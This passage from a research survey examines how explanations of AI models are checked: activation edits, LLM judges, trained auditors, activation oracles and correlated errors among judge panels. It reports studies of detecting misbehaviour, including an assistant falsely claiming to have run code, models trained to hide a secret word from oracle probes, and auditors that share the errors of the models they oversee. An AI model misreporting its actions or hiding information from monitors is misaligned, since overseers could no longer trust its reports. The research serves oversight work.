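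A fact-checking reward may even discourage true claims about the model's thinking. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that the model represented Texas internally before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento". A description that mentioned Texas would therefore report a real step in the computation, but the exact-match score would count it as an error because the word "Texas" does not appear in the question.

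Bazzani and Mossing's results may show this effect. They added concepts to the target's activations and checked whether the verbalizer mentioned them. It mentioned them less often after the final stage of fact-checking. The added concepts are in the activation but not in the passage, so a verbalizer that has learned to stay close to the passage might omit them. Lek and colleagues avoided rewarding agreement with the source text for a similar reason. They expected such a reward to push descriptions away from information found only in the activation.

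To test a claim about what a state does, researchers have to change the state, and the reconstructor gives them a convenient way to do it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house".

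The experiment does not fully confirm the original description, because adding a push towards "mouse" might make the model produce that word regardless of what it had been planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit had not mentioned odd numbers.

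Šekrst and Geld propose making such tests routine. If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim, and the evaluator should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the evaluator can add the difference to the target's activation and see whether the target's behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. Even with such a result, they dispute Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' conclusion that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward, because the added difference might have acted like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state influences the choice of number, but leave open whether "belief" is the right word for that state.

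## Judges and trained auditors that grade explanations directly

All the methods so far use an explanation for something else, such as predicting a new decision or rebuilding an activation. A simpler method is to show the explanation to an auditor and ask for a grade. The auditor can be a language model with no special training for the task, usually called a judge, or a model trained on thousands of explanations paired with verdicts. Either kind returns a verdict in one step, which would suit a bank that issues thousands of refusal notices a week.

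### Asking a language model for a rating

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of predictive models from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. The faithfulness question was "How closely does the explanation reflect the real reasoning of the ML model?" The explanations came from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which lists changes to the input that would reverse the prediction. The researchers prompted GPT-5.4 to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. The full experiment produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

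The researchers compared these ratings with those of 48 participants, who saw explanations of a prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. The main comparison used four explanations, each rated on eight qualities. Across the 32 pairs of average ratings, the rank correlation between the human and GPT-5.4 averages was 0.693.

This figure is less informative than it looks because it pools ratings of different qualities. If people and GPT-5.4 both rate explanations in general high on clarity and low on actionability (how much they help someone decide what to do), the 32 pairs will correlate even if GPT-5.4 cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one. The correlations within each quality avoid this problem, but each is based on only four explanations. They ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 almost reversed the human order. The correlation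 for faithfulness was 0.8, but two random rankings of four items will have a correlation of 0.8 or higher one time in six.

The faithfulness ratings have a more serious problem, because GPT-5.4 could not run the model or look inside it. It received the explanation, the prediction, some of the input values and a description that named the type of model and the explanation method. The explanation method accounted for an estimated 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings, and SHAP received the highest. Among the models, logistic regression, which has a reputation for being easy to interpret, was rated highest. SHAP's explanations may have been more faithful, but GPT-5.4's ratings may also reflect SHAP's reputation in its training data.

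A removal test gives some support to the less flattering reading. For the SHAP and LIME explanations, the faithfulness ratings correlated at −0.127 with a score based on removing the highest-ranked features. Removal scores have faults, but the ratings of a judge that could recognise faithfulness would probably match them better than this. The ratings correlated strongly, at up to 0.749, with measures of whether an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that this may only be because SHAP is both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with the method names removed or swapped.

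### Using models in place of human participants

A language model can also use an explanation instead of rating it. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on adapted versions of five published user studies. In one of the original studies, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to differ for the prediction to change, later got 63.6% of new cases right, compared with 61.4% for those who had seen causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. The other four studies were about improving a classifier's training data, deciding when to rely on a classifier, choosing films and acting on advice after a loan refusal.

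Kenny and colleagues tested whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had. For the blood-alcohol study, they replaced the real data with artificial data that had feature names like "x1", because the models had probably seen the real formula in training. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly. Across all five studies, the average rank correlation was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Three of the studies compared only three types of explanation, so swapping two adjacent types was enough to lower a model's correlation from 1 to 0.5.

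A model's scores can preserve the human order even if they are far from the human scores. Let μ be the average human score with a given type of explanation, and let ε be the model's average minus the human one. The model is certain to put explanations i and j in the human order if

|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|

For example, if a model scores 20 points higher than people with both counterfactual and causal explanations, the order of the two stays the same. If it scores 20 points higher with counterfactual explanations and 23 points higher with causal ones, its scores are 83.6% and 84.4%, and the order reverses because the three-point difference in its errors is larger than the 2.2-point gap between the human scores.

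The models are therefore least reliable when two explanations are about equally good, which is often when a researcher most wants to run a study. In the study on improving training data, two Claude models had correlations of −0.50. In another experiment, the models classified texts so well without explanations that the explanations could help only a little. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement human studies rather than replace them, for instance to choose which explanations to test on people.

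These experiments measure usefulness, and human behaviour is the right standard for that, as it is for clarity and plausibility. But agreement with people is poor evidence of faithfulness. The bank's loan officers don't know how the classifier works, so a judge that agreed with them perfectly would be no better than they are at recognising a faithful explanation.

*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) scores an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness separately. It measures plausibility by consistency and by similarity to an expert's explanation. The researchers asked the language model Gemma 7B whether it is appropriate to transplant kidneys from elderly donors into young recipients. Its explanation scored 0.87 for plausibility but only 0.47 for faithfulness, a difference that the combined score of 0.61 does not show. A standard measure of similarity in meaning is not enough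 for the comparison with an expert, because it gave 0.88 to gibberish about a "testbed" when the expert's text was about pain relief for broken ribs. *LExT* therefore also checks whether the two texts mention the same medical terms, which reduced that score to zero.

### Training an auditor on proxy labels

An auditor with no access to the target model can still learn from someone who has it. The bank could train one as follows:

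1. Choose a proxy that it can measure. For example, it could replace the value of the feature named in an explanation and check whether the classifier's decision changes.
2. Apply this test to 20,000 past explanations and label each one faithful or unfaithful.
3. Train a model to predict the label from the application, the decision and the explanation. The model returns a probability that the explanation would pass.
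4. Set thresholds using explanations kept out of the training data. The bank might accept an explanation when the probability is above 0.9 and reject it when the probability is below 0.2.
5. Let the auditor abstain in between, and either run the real test on those explanations or send them to a person.

The bank has little reason to train an auditor to predict the result of a test on a small classifier, because running the test takes almost no compute and gives a more reliable result than a prediction. Training makes more sense when each test requires many runs of a large model, or when the auditor must work where nobody can alter the inputs. Researchers also hope that an auditor trained on testable claims will be able to judge claims that have no clean test, such as whether a model acted differently because it suspected it was being evaluated. But without a clean test, it is hard to check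 whether the auditor's skill carries over to those claims.

### Labels from interventions on the target model

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on three types of label. These explainers produce descriptions or predictions instead of grading them, but an auditor could learn from the same labels.

- For feature descriptions, the explainer receives an internal feature in place of a word and describes what activates it. The labels are existing descriptions written by an automatic procedure.
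- For activation patching, the target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace one of its activations with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
- For input ablation, the target reads a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes when the researchers remove the hint, and to what.

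Training raised the share of Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself that were completely correct from 5.0% to 64.0% in the patching cases and from 8.9% to 83.4% in the hint cases. Before training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed about half the time.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for the causes of a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations, whereas researchers in hint experiments plant the likely cause themselves. Their system, CHIVE, runs a target model 30 times on each of many prompts, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An investigating model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 responses.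 When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in one of 30, so the misleading names were apparently responsible.

The labels come from these measurements, not from the investigator's opinion. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. The renaming changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about it is labelled true. Leaving out the middle cases gives cleaner labels but makes the task easier than a real auditor's, since many explanations cite something that had a moderate effect.

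They trained two target models to answer yes or no to such claims about themselves. A model doing this is acting as an auditor, because it judges a claim that somebody else has made. One of the two, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, had also investigated itself, so its improvement did not depend on a stronger model. Both improved substantially on new investigations, on conversations from a different source, and on hint experiments that were not used in training. But on the new investigations they only matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the transcript and had no such training.

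Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behavior in their own words. The results were weaker, which suggests that learning to check a proposed cause is easier than learning to find one. On hint questions, the large model's accuracy in attributing its answer to the hint rose from 0.59 to 0.68, while the smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve. On the new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak simulators predict the target but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

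Karvonen and colleagues gave an auditor, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools for reading the target's activations, including the natural language autoencoder and sparse autoencoders. None of them improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

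*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an auditor that checks a model's behaviour rather than its explanations. The researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and assistant roles. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can read its activations, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant. For some of the training labels, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to work out from the response why the assistant used that style. For others, the observer had to predict the assistant's response before seeing it.

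The researchers tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data, such as flattering the user, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. They scored each auditor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case of misbehaviour above a random innocent case. Guessing gives 0.5. The observer scored 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the transcript and 0.776 when the researchers asked the assistant directly. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when asked, while the observer reported that the assistant had not run anything. The experiments covered one target model and only yes-or-no questions, so they do not show how accurate the observer's longer answers are.

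### Whether a model reads itself better than another model does

If a model has information about itself that no outsider can get, its best auditor may be a copy of itself. Researchers usually test for this privileged access by training the target model and a different model on the same data about the target, then comparing how well they do on new cases.

| Study | Task | Target trained on itself | Different model trained on the target |
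|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Describe features of Llama-3.1-8B (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Li and colleagues | Predict activation patching in Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Li and colleagues | Predict the effect of removing a hint from Qwen3-8B's input | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict the effect of editing a prompt | No advantage | Matches the target |
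| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Detect misbehaviour by Qwen3.6-27B (AUROC) | 0.907 | 0.684 (Inkling-Small), 0.647 (Nemotron 3 Super) |

Most of these comparisons favour the target, but not necessarily because it has insight into its own reasons. In the feature task, an older model, Llama-3-8B, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, with a score of 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format, but 74.1 when the researchers fitted the conversion beforehand. The scores apparently depended on how similar the two models' activations were, which doesn't require self-knowledge but is useful to know when choosing an auditor.

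Similar activations are a less plausible explanation for the hint result, because the explainer there receives only text. But a copy of Qwen3-8B can work out what Qwen3-8B would say without the hint by answering the question itself, whereas Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets right and wrong. This difference may also help explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage with the same pair of models. Their claims are about things like a coding mistake in a long response, and a model cannot easily reproduce thirty such responses before answering yes or no.

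The large gap in the observer experiment is also hard to interpret. After training, both outside models scored lower than the outside model that had only read the transcript, which scored 0.828. They may have been weaker to begin with, or the training may have suited them badly, and either would widen the gap. The paper leaves open whether the observer reports internal states or has just learned to predict the assistant well. A copy of the target can be a good auditor for some tasks, but these results do not establish that it has access to its own reasons, and it may repeat the target's mistakes.

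### When the proxy is wrong

Suppose the bank's proxy gives the right verdict on 80% of explanations, and its trained auditor agrees with the proxy on 90%. How often is the auditor right? Out of 1,000 explanations, the proxy is wrong on about 200, and the auditor disagrees with the proxy on about 100. Since there are only two possible verdicts, each disagreement either corrects one of the proxy's errors or replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one.

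If the disagreements have nothing to do with the proxy's errors, 20 of them will fall on errors and correct them, and the other 80 will spoil correct verdicts. The auditor is then right about 800 + 20 − 80 = 740 explanations, or 74%. If all 100 disagreements correct errors, it is right 90% of the time. If none do, it is right 70% of the time. In general, if a is the rate of agreement with the proxy and q is the proxy's accuracy, and the two add up to at least 1, then

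a + q − 1 ≤ auditor's accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − q|

The bank can measure a by testing the auditor on proxy labels held out of training, but this doesn't show where in the range the auditor's accuracy lies. Accuracy can also drop as agreement rises. An auditor that matched the proxy perfectly would be right 80% of the time, so further training could raise its agreement from 90% to 100% while lowering its accuracy from 90% to 80%.

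A model trained on a proxy's labels can be more accurate than the proxy if the proxy's errors are random. Suppose the proxy labels 20 of 100 very similar, faithful explanations as unfaithful, and nothing distinguishes those 20 from the rest. A model that does not memorise individual cases will learn that each of the 100 has a probability of about 0.8 of being faithful. With a threshold of 0.5, it will accept them all, so it will agree with the proxy 80% of the time and be right 100% of the time. In practice the noise averages out only partly, because some kinds of explanation are rare and large models can memorise wrong labels.

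Chance can cause errors in labels like CHIVE's. Suppose a behaviour occurs in half of a model's responses, and an edit to the prompt has no effect on it. With 30 responses to each version of the prompt, the edit will appear to move the rate by 50 percentage points or more about once in 7,000 tries. With ten responses to each, the number Karvonen and colleagues used for their training data, this will happen about 4% of the time. Labels based on so few responses can be good enough for training, where the errors can average out, but not for the final evaluation.

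Li and colleagues trained a model to describe features, using existing descriptions as labels. A simulator predicted a feature's activations slightly better from the trained model's descriptions than from the labels, scoring 45.1 and 43.3 out of 100 respectively. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels. The trained model may have averaged out some of that noise.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used much poorer labels to train language models to explain their own classifications by naming the most important word. To make the labels, they hid each word in turn and chose the one whose absence most reduced the model's confidence. They call these labels "pseudo-faithful". An explanation passes their test if hiding the named word changes the model's answer. For a 7-billion-parameter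 model judging the sentiment of short messages, only 34.2% of the labels passed. The figure is low partly because each label names only one word, when several may matter together.

Training on these labels still raised the share of the model's own explanations that passed from 12.0% to 30.0%. For a 13-billion-parameter model that had to change one word to reverse its answer, the share rose from 30.3% to 59.5%, although only 43.5% of the labels had passed. The comparison is rough because Doi and colleagues left out responses that broke the rules of the task. In a few combinations of model and task, the score fell. The test also closely resembles the procedure that produced the labels, so a higher score mainly shows that the model learned what it was trained to do.

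Systematic errors in the proxy labels do not average out. Under the bank's two-part rule, the proxy labels the explanation "low income" unfaithful for every applicant who also has a listed postcode, which is an error if the bank wants its notices to give a sufficient reason. The auditor can identify these applicants from their applications, so it will learn to reject their explanations too, and more training data will only increase its confidence. Abstention will not help, because the auditor abstains when its confidence is low, and these labels are perfectly predictable. Testing the auditor on held-out labels will not reveal the problem either, because they contain the same error.

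### What human ratings add to the labels

An auditor can learn from people's judgments as well as from automatic tests. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) uses both in REX, a "rejector" that withholds a model's prediction when the explanation is not good enough. Earlier rejectors withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, but the predictions they let through can still have bad explanations, since a model can reach the right answer confidently by relying on an irrelevant feature.

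REX is a simple classifier that estimates an explanation's quality from the attribution, a faithfulness score from an automatic test and a stability score, which measures whether the explainer gives conflicting explanations of the same prediction. If the estimate is below a threshold, the user sees neither the prediction nor the explanation. The user can set the threshold so that the number of rejections matches the number of cases people have time to handle, or so that the share of rejections equals the share of poor explanations in the training data.

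In the main experiments, an explanation counted as good only if it was plausible and was not among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable. The researchers simulated plausibility judgments by comparing each attribution with a list of features that ought to matter, which for the medical data came from clinical guidelines. REX separated good explanations from bad ones better than every alternative on all five datasets, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.99. On sleep data, a rejector based on the model's confidence scored 0.24, so the explanations of confident predictions tended to be worse than those of uncertain ones.

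REX had an advantage because its inputs included the faithfulness and stability scores that helped to define the labels. It could learn those two conditions by finding the right cut-offs. The human labels show whether people find an explanation satisfactory, which an automatic test cannot. Stradiotti and colleagues argue that unsatisfactory explanations cannot be found without human feedback, and they collected 1,050 explanations with five human annotations each.

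The loan officers' labels are worth paying for if a bank wants its customers to understand and accept its notices, but they can mislead a bank that wants to know how its classifier works. An explanation that correctly attributes a decision to an empty address line would pass the tests of faithfulness and stability, but the loan officers would call it implausible, and REX would learn to reject it. The bank could avoid this by training separate auditors for faithfulness and plausibility and looking closely at the explanations on which they disagree.

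### Combining several proxies

*Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out when it is justified to use several faulty proxies and look for what they agree on. Its example is a website that wants to explain why a user likes jazz. Nobody can observe the preference, so the site must rely on proxies such as purchases, star ratings and a profile written by a language model. A model of the purchases might identify average price as important, while a model of the written profiles might identify the tone of the user's reviews. Each feature may reflect only how that proxy works.

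Zhang and colleagues put all the proxies on the same scale, then treat each proxy's attribution for a feature as the true attribution plus an error specific to that proxy. They assume nothing about the size or direction of the errors. If more than half of the proxies are free of error for a given user and feature, the median across all proxies is the true value. For example, if five proxies give −0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, and at most two are wrong, the true value must be 0.3.

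When half or more of the proxies may be wrong, no method can guarantee finding the true value. Suppose two proxies give 0.3 and two give −0.2. The true value could be either 0.3 or −0.2, and the observations would be the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can determine which is right. The same problem arises with only two proxies if one may be wrong.

Real proxies are never exactly right, so Zhang and colleagues also allow the good ones a small error ε. If there are K proxies and at most r are bad, the compatible values are all those that lie within ε of at least K − r proxies. Take five proxies, at most two of them bad, with ε = 0.05:

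- If the proxies give −0.30, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.50, the compatible values run from 0.09 to 0.15. All are positive, so the auditor can say that the feature counts in favour of the preference.
- If the three middle values are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 instead, the compatible values run from −0.01 to 0.07. The feature could count slightly for or against, so the auditor must abstain.
- If the proxies give −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, no value is close enough to three of them. At least one of the assumptions must be false, though the result does not show which.

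In simulations where the researchers knew the truth and set r and ε correctly, the compatible values always included the true one. In the two settings they report in most detail, the method gave a direction for 95.4% and 97.1% of the features that mattered, and none of these directions was wrong. But the method depended heavily on the assumptions. With ε at half its true value, the compatible values included the true one in only 12% and 23% of cases. With r set to one when two proxies were bad, no values were compatible.

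The same counting applies to yes-or-no verdicts on an explanation. Suppose the bank uses three tests, each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority verdict is right only 80% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is no more reliable than a single test. At least two of the three verdicts always agree, so the bank can't use them to check the assumption that at most one is wrong and needs some other reason to believe it.

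Zhang and colleagues argue that agreement among proxies of any kind cannot show that most of them are sound, because a shared bias would produce the same agreement. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a separate set of cases where the truth is known or knowledge of how each proxy works.

Zhang and colleagues' study of Amazon customers shows how demanding this guarantee is. They explained preferences for four kinds of music using three proxies: customers' behaviour and profiles written by two language models. Both language models read the same purchase history, so both profiles could be wrong for the same reason, and the guarantee would then not apply. The researchers also modelled customers' later ratings and used those models to attribute preferences to features. The median of the three proxies agreed better with these attributions than behaviour alone did on whether a feature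 counted for or against a preference. But the models predicted the later ratings poorly, so this is weak evidence about the customers' real preferences. The compatible values seldom all had the same sign, so the auditor usually had to abstain.

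## How an auditor comes to share the errors of the model it checks

Suppose the bank's explainer gives a false reason for 200 of every 1,000 decisions, and the auditor misjudges 200 of the 1,000 explanations. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the auditor will accept about 40 of the false explanations and reject about 160 true ones. If the mistakes fall on the same cases, it will accept all 1,000 explanations and catch none of the false ones, although its accuracy is 80% in both cases.

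An auditor shares errors with the model it checks, or with other auditors, when they get the same cases wrong more often than chance would predict. This can happen because the auditor has the same weights as that model, because it learned from similar data, because it and the explainer learned from the same faulty score, or because training has taught the explainer to satisfy the auditor.

### Reading a model with a copy of itself

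The closest possible relative of a target model is a copy of it, and several tools for reading activations are adapted copies. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder always writes the same kind of description, whereas an oracle can answer any question an investigator asks. In the version built by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, it works like this:

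1. The target model reads a text, and a program records its activations at one layer.
2. The oracle receives a question, such as "What is the secret word?", preceded by one placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. Early in the oracle's computation, the program adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, after scaling v to the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
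4. The oracle answers in ordinary words.

The training set has about a million questions whose answers are known from the text. Some ask about the instructions the target was following, such as the tone it should take. Others ask for a yes-or-no judgment about the text, or for the words just before or after the recorded ones.

All the training activations came from the ordinary version of each model, but the oracles could also read activations from altered versions. In one test, the altered models played Taboo, giving clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability tool. On three of the four kinds of test, the best oracles matched or beat every rival method.

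Such a test means little unless the secret is missing from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Its answers would then contain nothing that an auditor couldn't learn by reading the transcript.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied what happens when an oracle is trained on activations from a model that is hiding something. An investigator who suspects a model might well train an oracle on it, hoping to produce a specialist. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and compared three kinds of oracle on each version. The table gives the results for models that gave helpful clues and had been fine-tuned only on the game.

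| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The drop from 94% to 71% suggests that training an oracle on any of the altered models made it somewhat worse. The further drop to 35% is specific to the hidden word. When the researchers trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf-hiding model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a moon-hiding model did the reverse.

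The failing oracles often gave a high probability to some other word, so an auditor that abstains when its confidence is low would not have caught these mistakes.

Information about the hidden word seems to have reached the oracles. A probe (a simple classifier that takes activations as input) used the oracle's own activations to predict which of the five words the target was hiding. The probe was right about 93% of the time when the target was giving clues, compared with 20% for guessing. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the activations for each word came from only two altered models, and the probe may have learned to recognise the models. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem for a similar probe of the target models. In a more convincing experiment, they removed the changes that training had made to some of the oracle's middle layers, and the probability of the hidden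 word went back up. Training had apparently changed how the oracle turned the information into an answer.

Every oracle started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, including the one that named the word 94% of the time. They differed only in which model's activations they were trained on, so the experiment does not show that an oracle inherits the tendency to hide the word from the target's weights. One possible explanation for their different results is that a model hiding "leaf" carries some trace of the word in its activations whatever the subject, while the answers to the training questions have nothing to do with leaves. An oracle trained on those activations would then do better in training by learning to ignore the trace. An oracle built from the altered weights might miss the word as often or more often, but the experiment did not include any.

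The study covers one fairly small base model and five artificial secrets. With stricter models, which refused to give clues, all the oracles did worse and differed less from each other. A goal that a model acquired in ordinary training might leave a different kind of trace.

### Similar training and similar mistakes

An auditor from another company shares none of the target's weights, but its developers probably trained it on much of the same text and in similar ways. Any measure of whether the two models make the same mistakes has to correct for their accuracy, because two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on more than 90% of questions even if their errors are unrelated.

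Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA for multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities they give to option o, the figure for one question is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over all the options. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models with average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the correct answer, and m options per question, it is

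a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

CAPA is 0 when two models agree no more often than unrelated models with the same accuracy would, and 1 when they always give the same answer. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. Unrelated models would agree on 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52% of the questions. If these two agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

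Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions were right. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation remained significant for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

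This can happen even if the judge does not recognise that a model is related to it. A judge that would itself wrongly answer B to a question will tend to accept B from any model that makes the same mistake. The same could happen with the bank's explanations. If the auditor and the explainer both tend to attribute loan decisions to income, the auditor will tend to accept "low income" as an explanation, whether or not the classifier used income.

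The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty seemed to explain little of the trend. If the trend continues, auditors will become less independent as they become more capable. The comparison used only multiple-choice questions, and today's models are far more capable than any in the study. The findings are also correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

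### How many votes a panel is worth

One response is to use several auditors and take the majority verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine language models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

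For any two judges, φ is the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. Suppose k judges all have errors with variance σ², and each pair has correlation φ. The average of their errors then has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For n independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel:

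effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 effective votes. Five judges with the same correlation would be worth 1.95, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best single judge, at 71.8%. If the nine judges had kept their individual patterns of error but erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more. On two other sets of language problems, the panel fell 14.0 and 7.6 points short of what independent judges would have scored, and the best single judge beat the panel on both.

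Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent errors.

More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's score by 0.2 points. Another method, which estimates each judge's typical errors from the votes, lowered it to 70.7%. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap. A method that weights judges by how their errors correlate closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

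Choosing judges from different companies made little difference either. Pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each company, the panel's effective votes fell to 1.93. Having the judges reason before they answered also lowered the number, to 1.94.

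Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, and a judge may reasonably disagree with the most common human label on those. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity seems to be a small part of the explanation. The predicted 94% is less certain, because it allows for difficulty by sorting the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, and pairs that are easy for people may still be hard for language models in general.

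### Different kinds of judge

A panel might do better if its members worked in different ways. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, while the language models reason before they answer. All five models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded.

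The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of texts, 84 in all, and examined the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were unrelated, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer to other cases with the same question and correct grade. The language models repeated the Decider's errors 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 47.9%.

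These results count against a common way to save money, in which a cheap auditor handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a better one. The cheap auditor never passes on its confident errors, and the better auditor would probably have repeated them. With language models from the same price tier as the backup, the arrangement cut costs, often by more than half, but it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight.

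Some of the repeated errors may not be errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human graders, 62 were on cases where the graders disagreed. The judges may also have lacked grading conventions that the human graders knew. Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate the effects of these causes from those of similar training.

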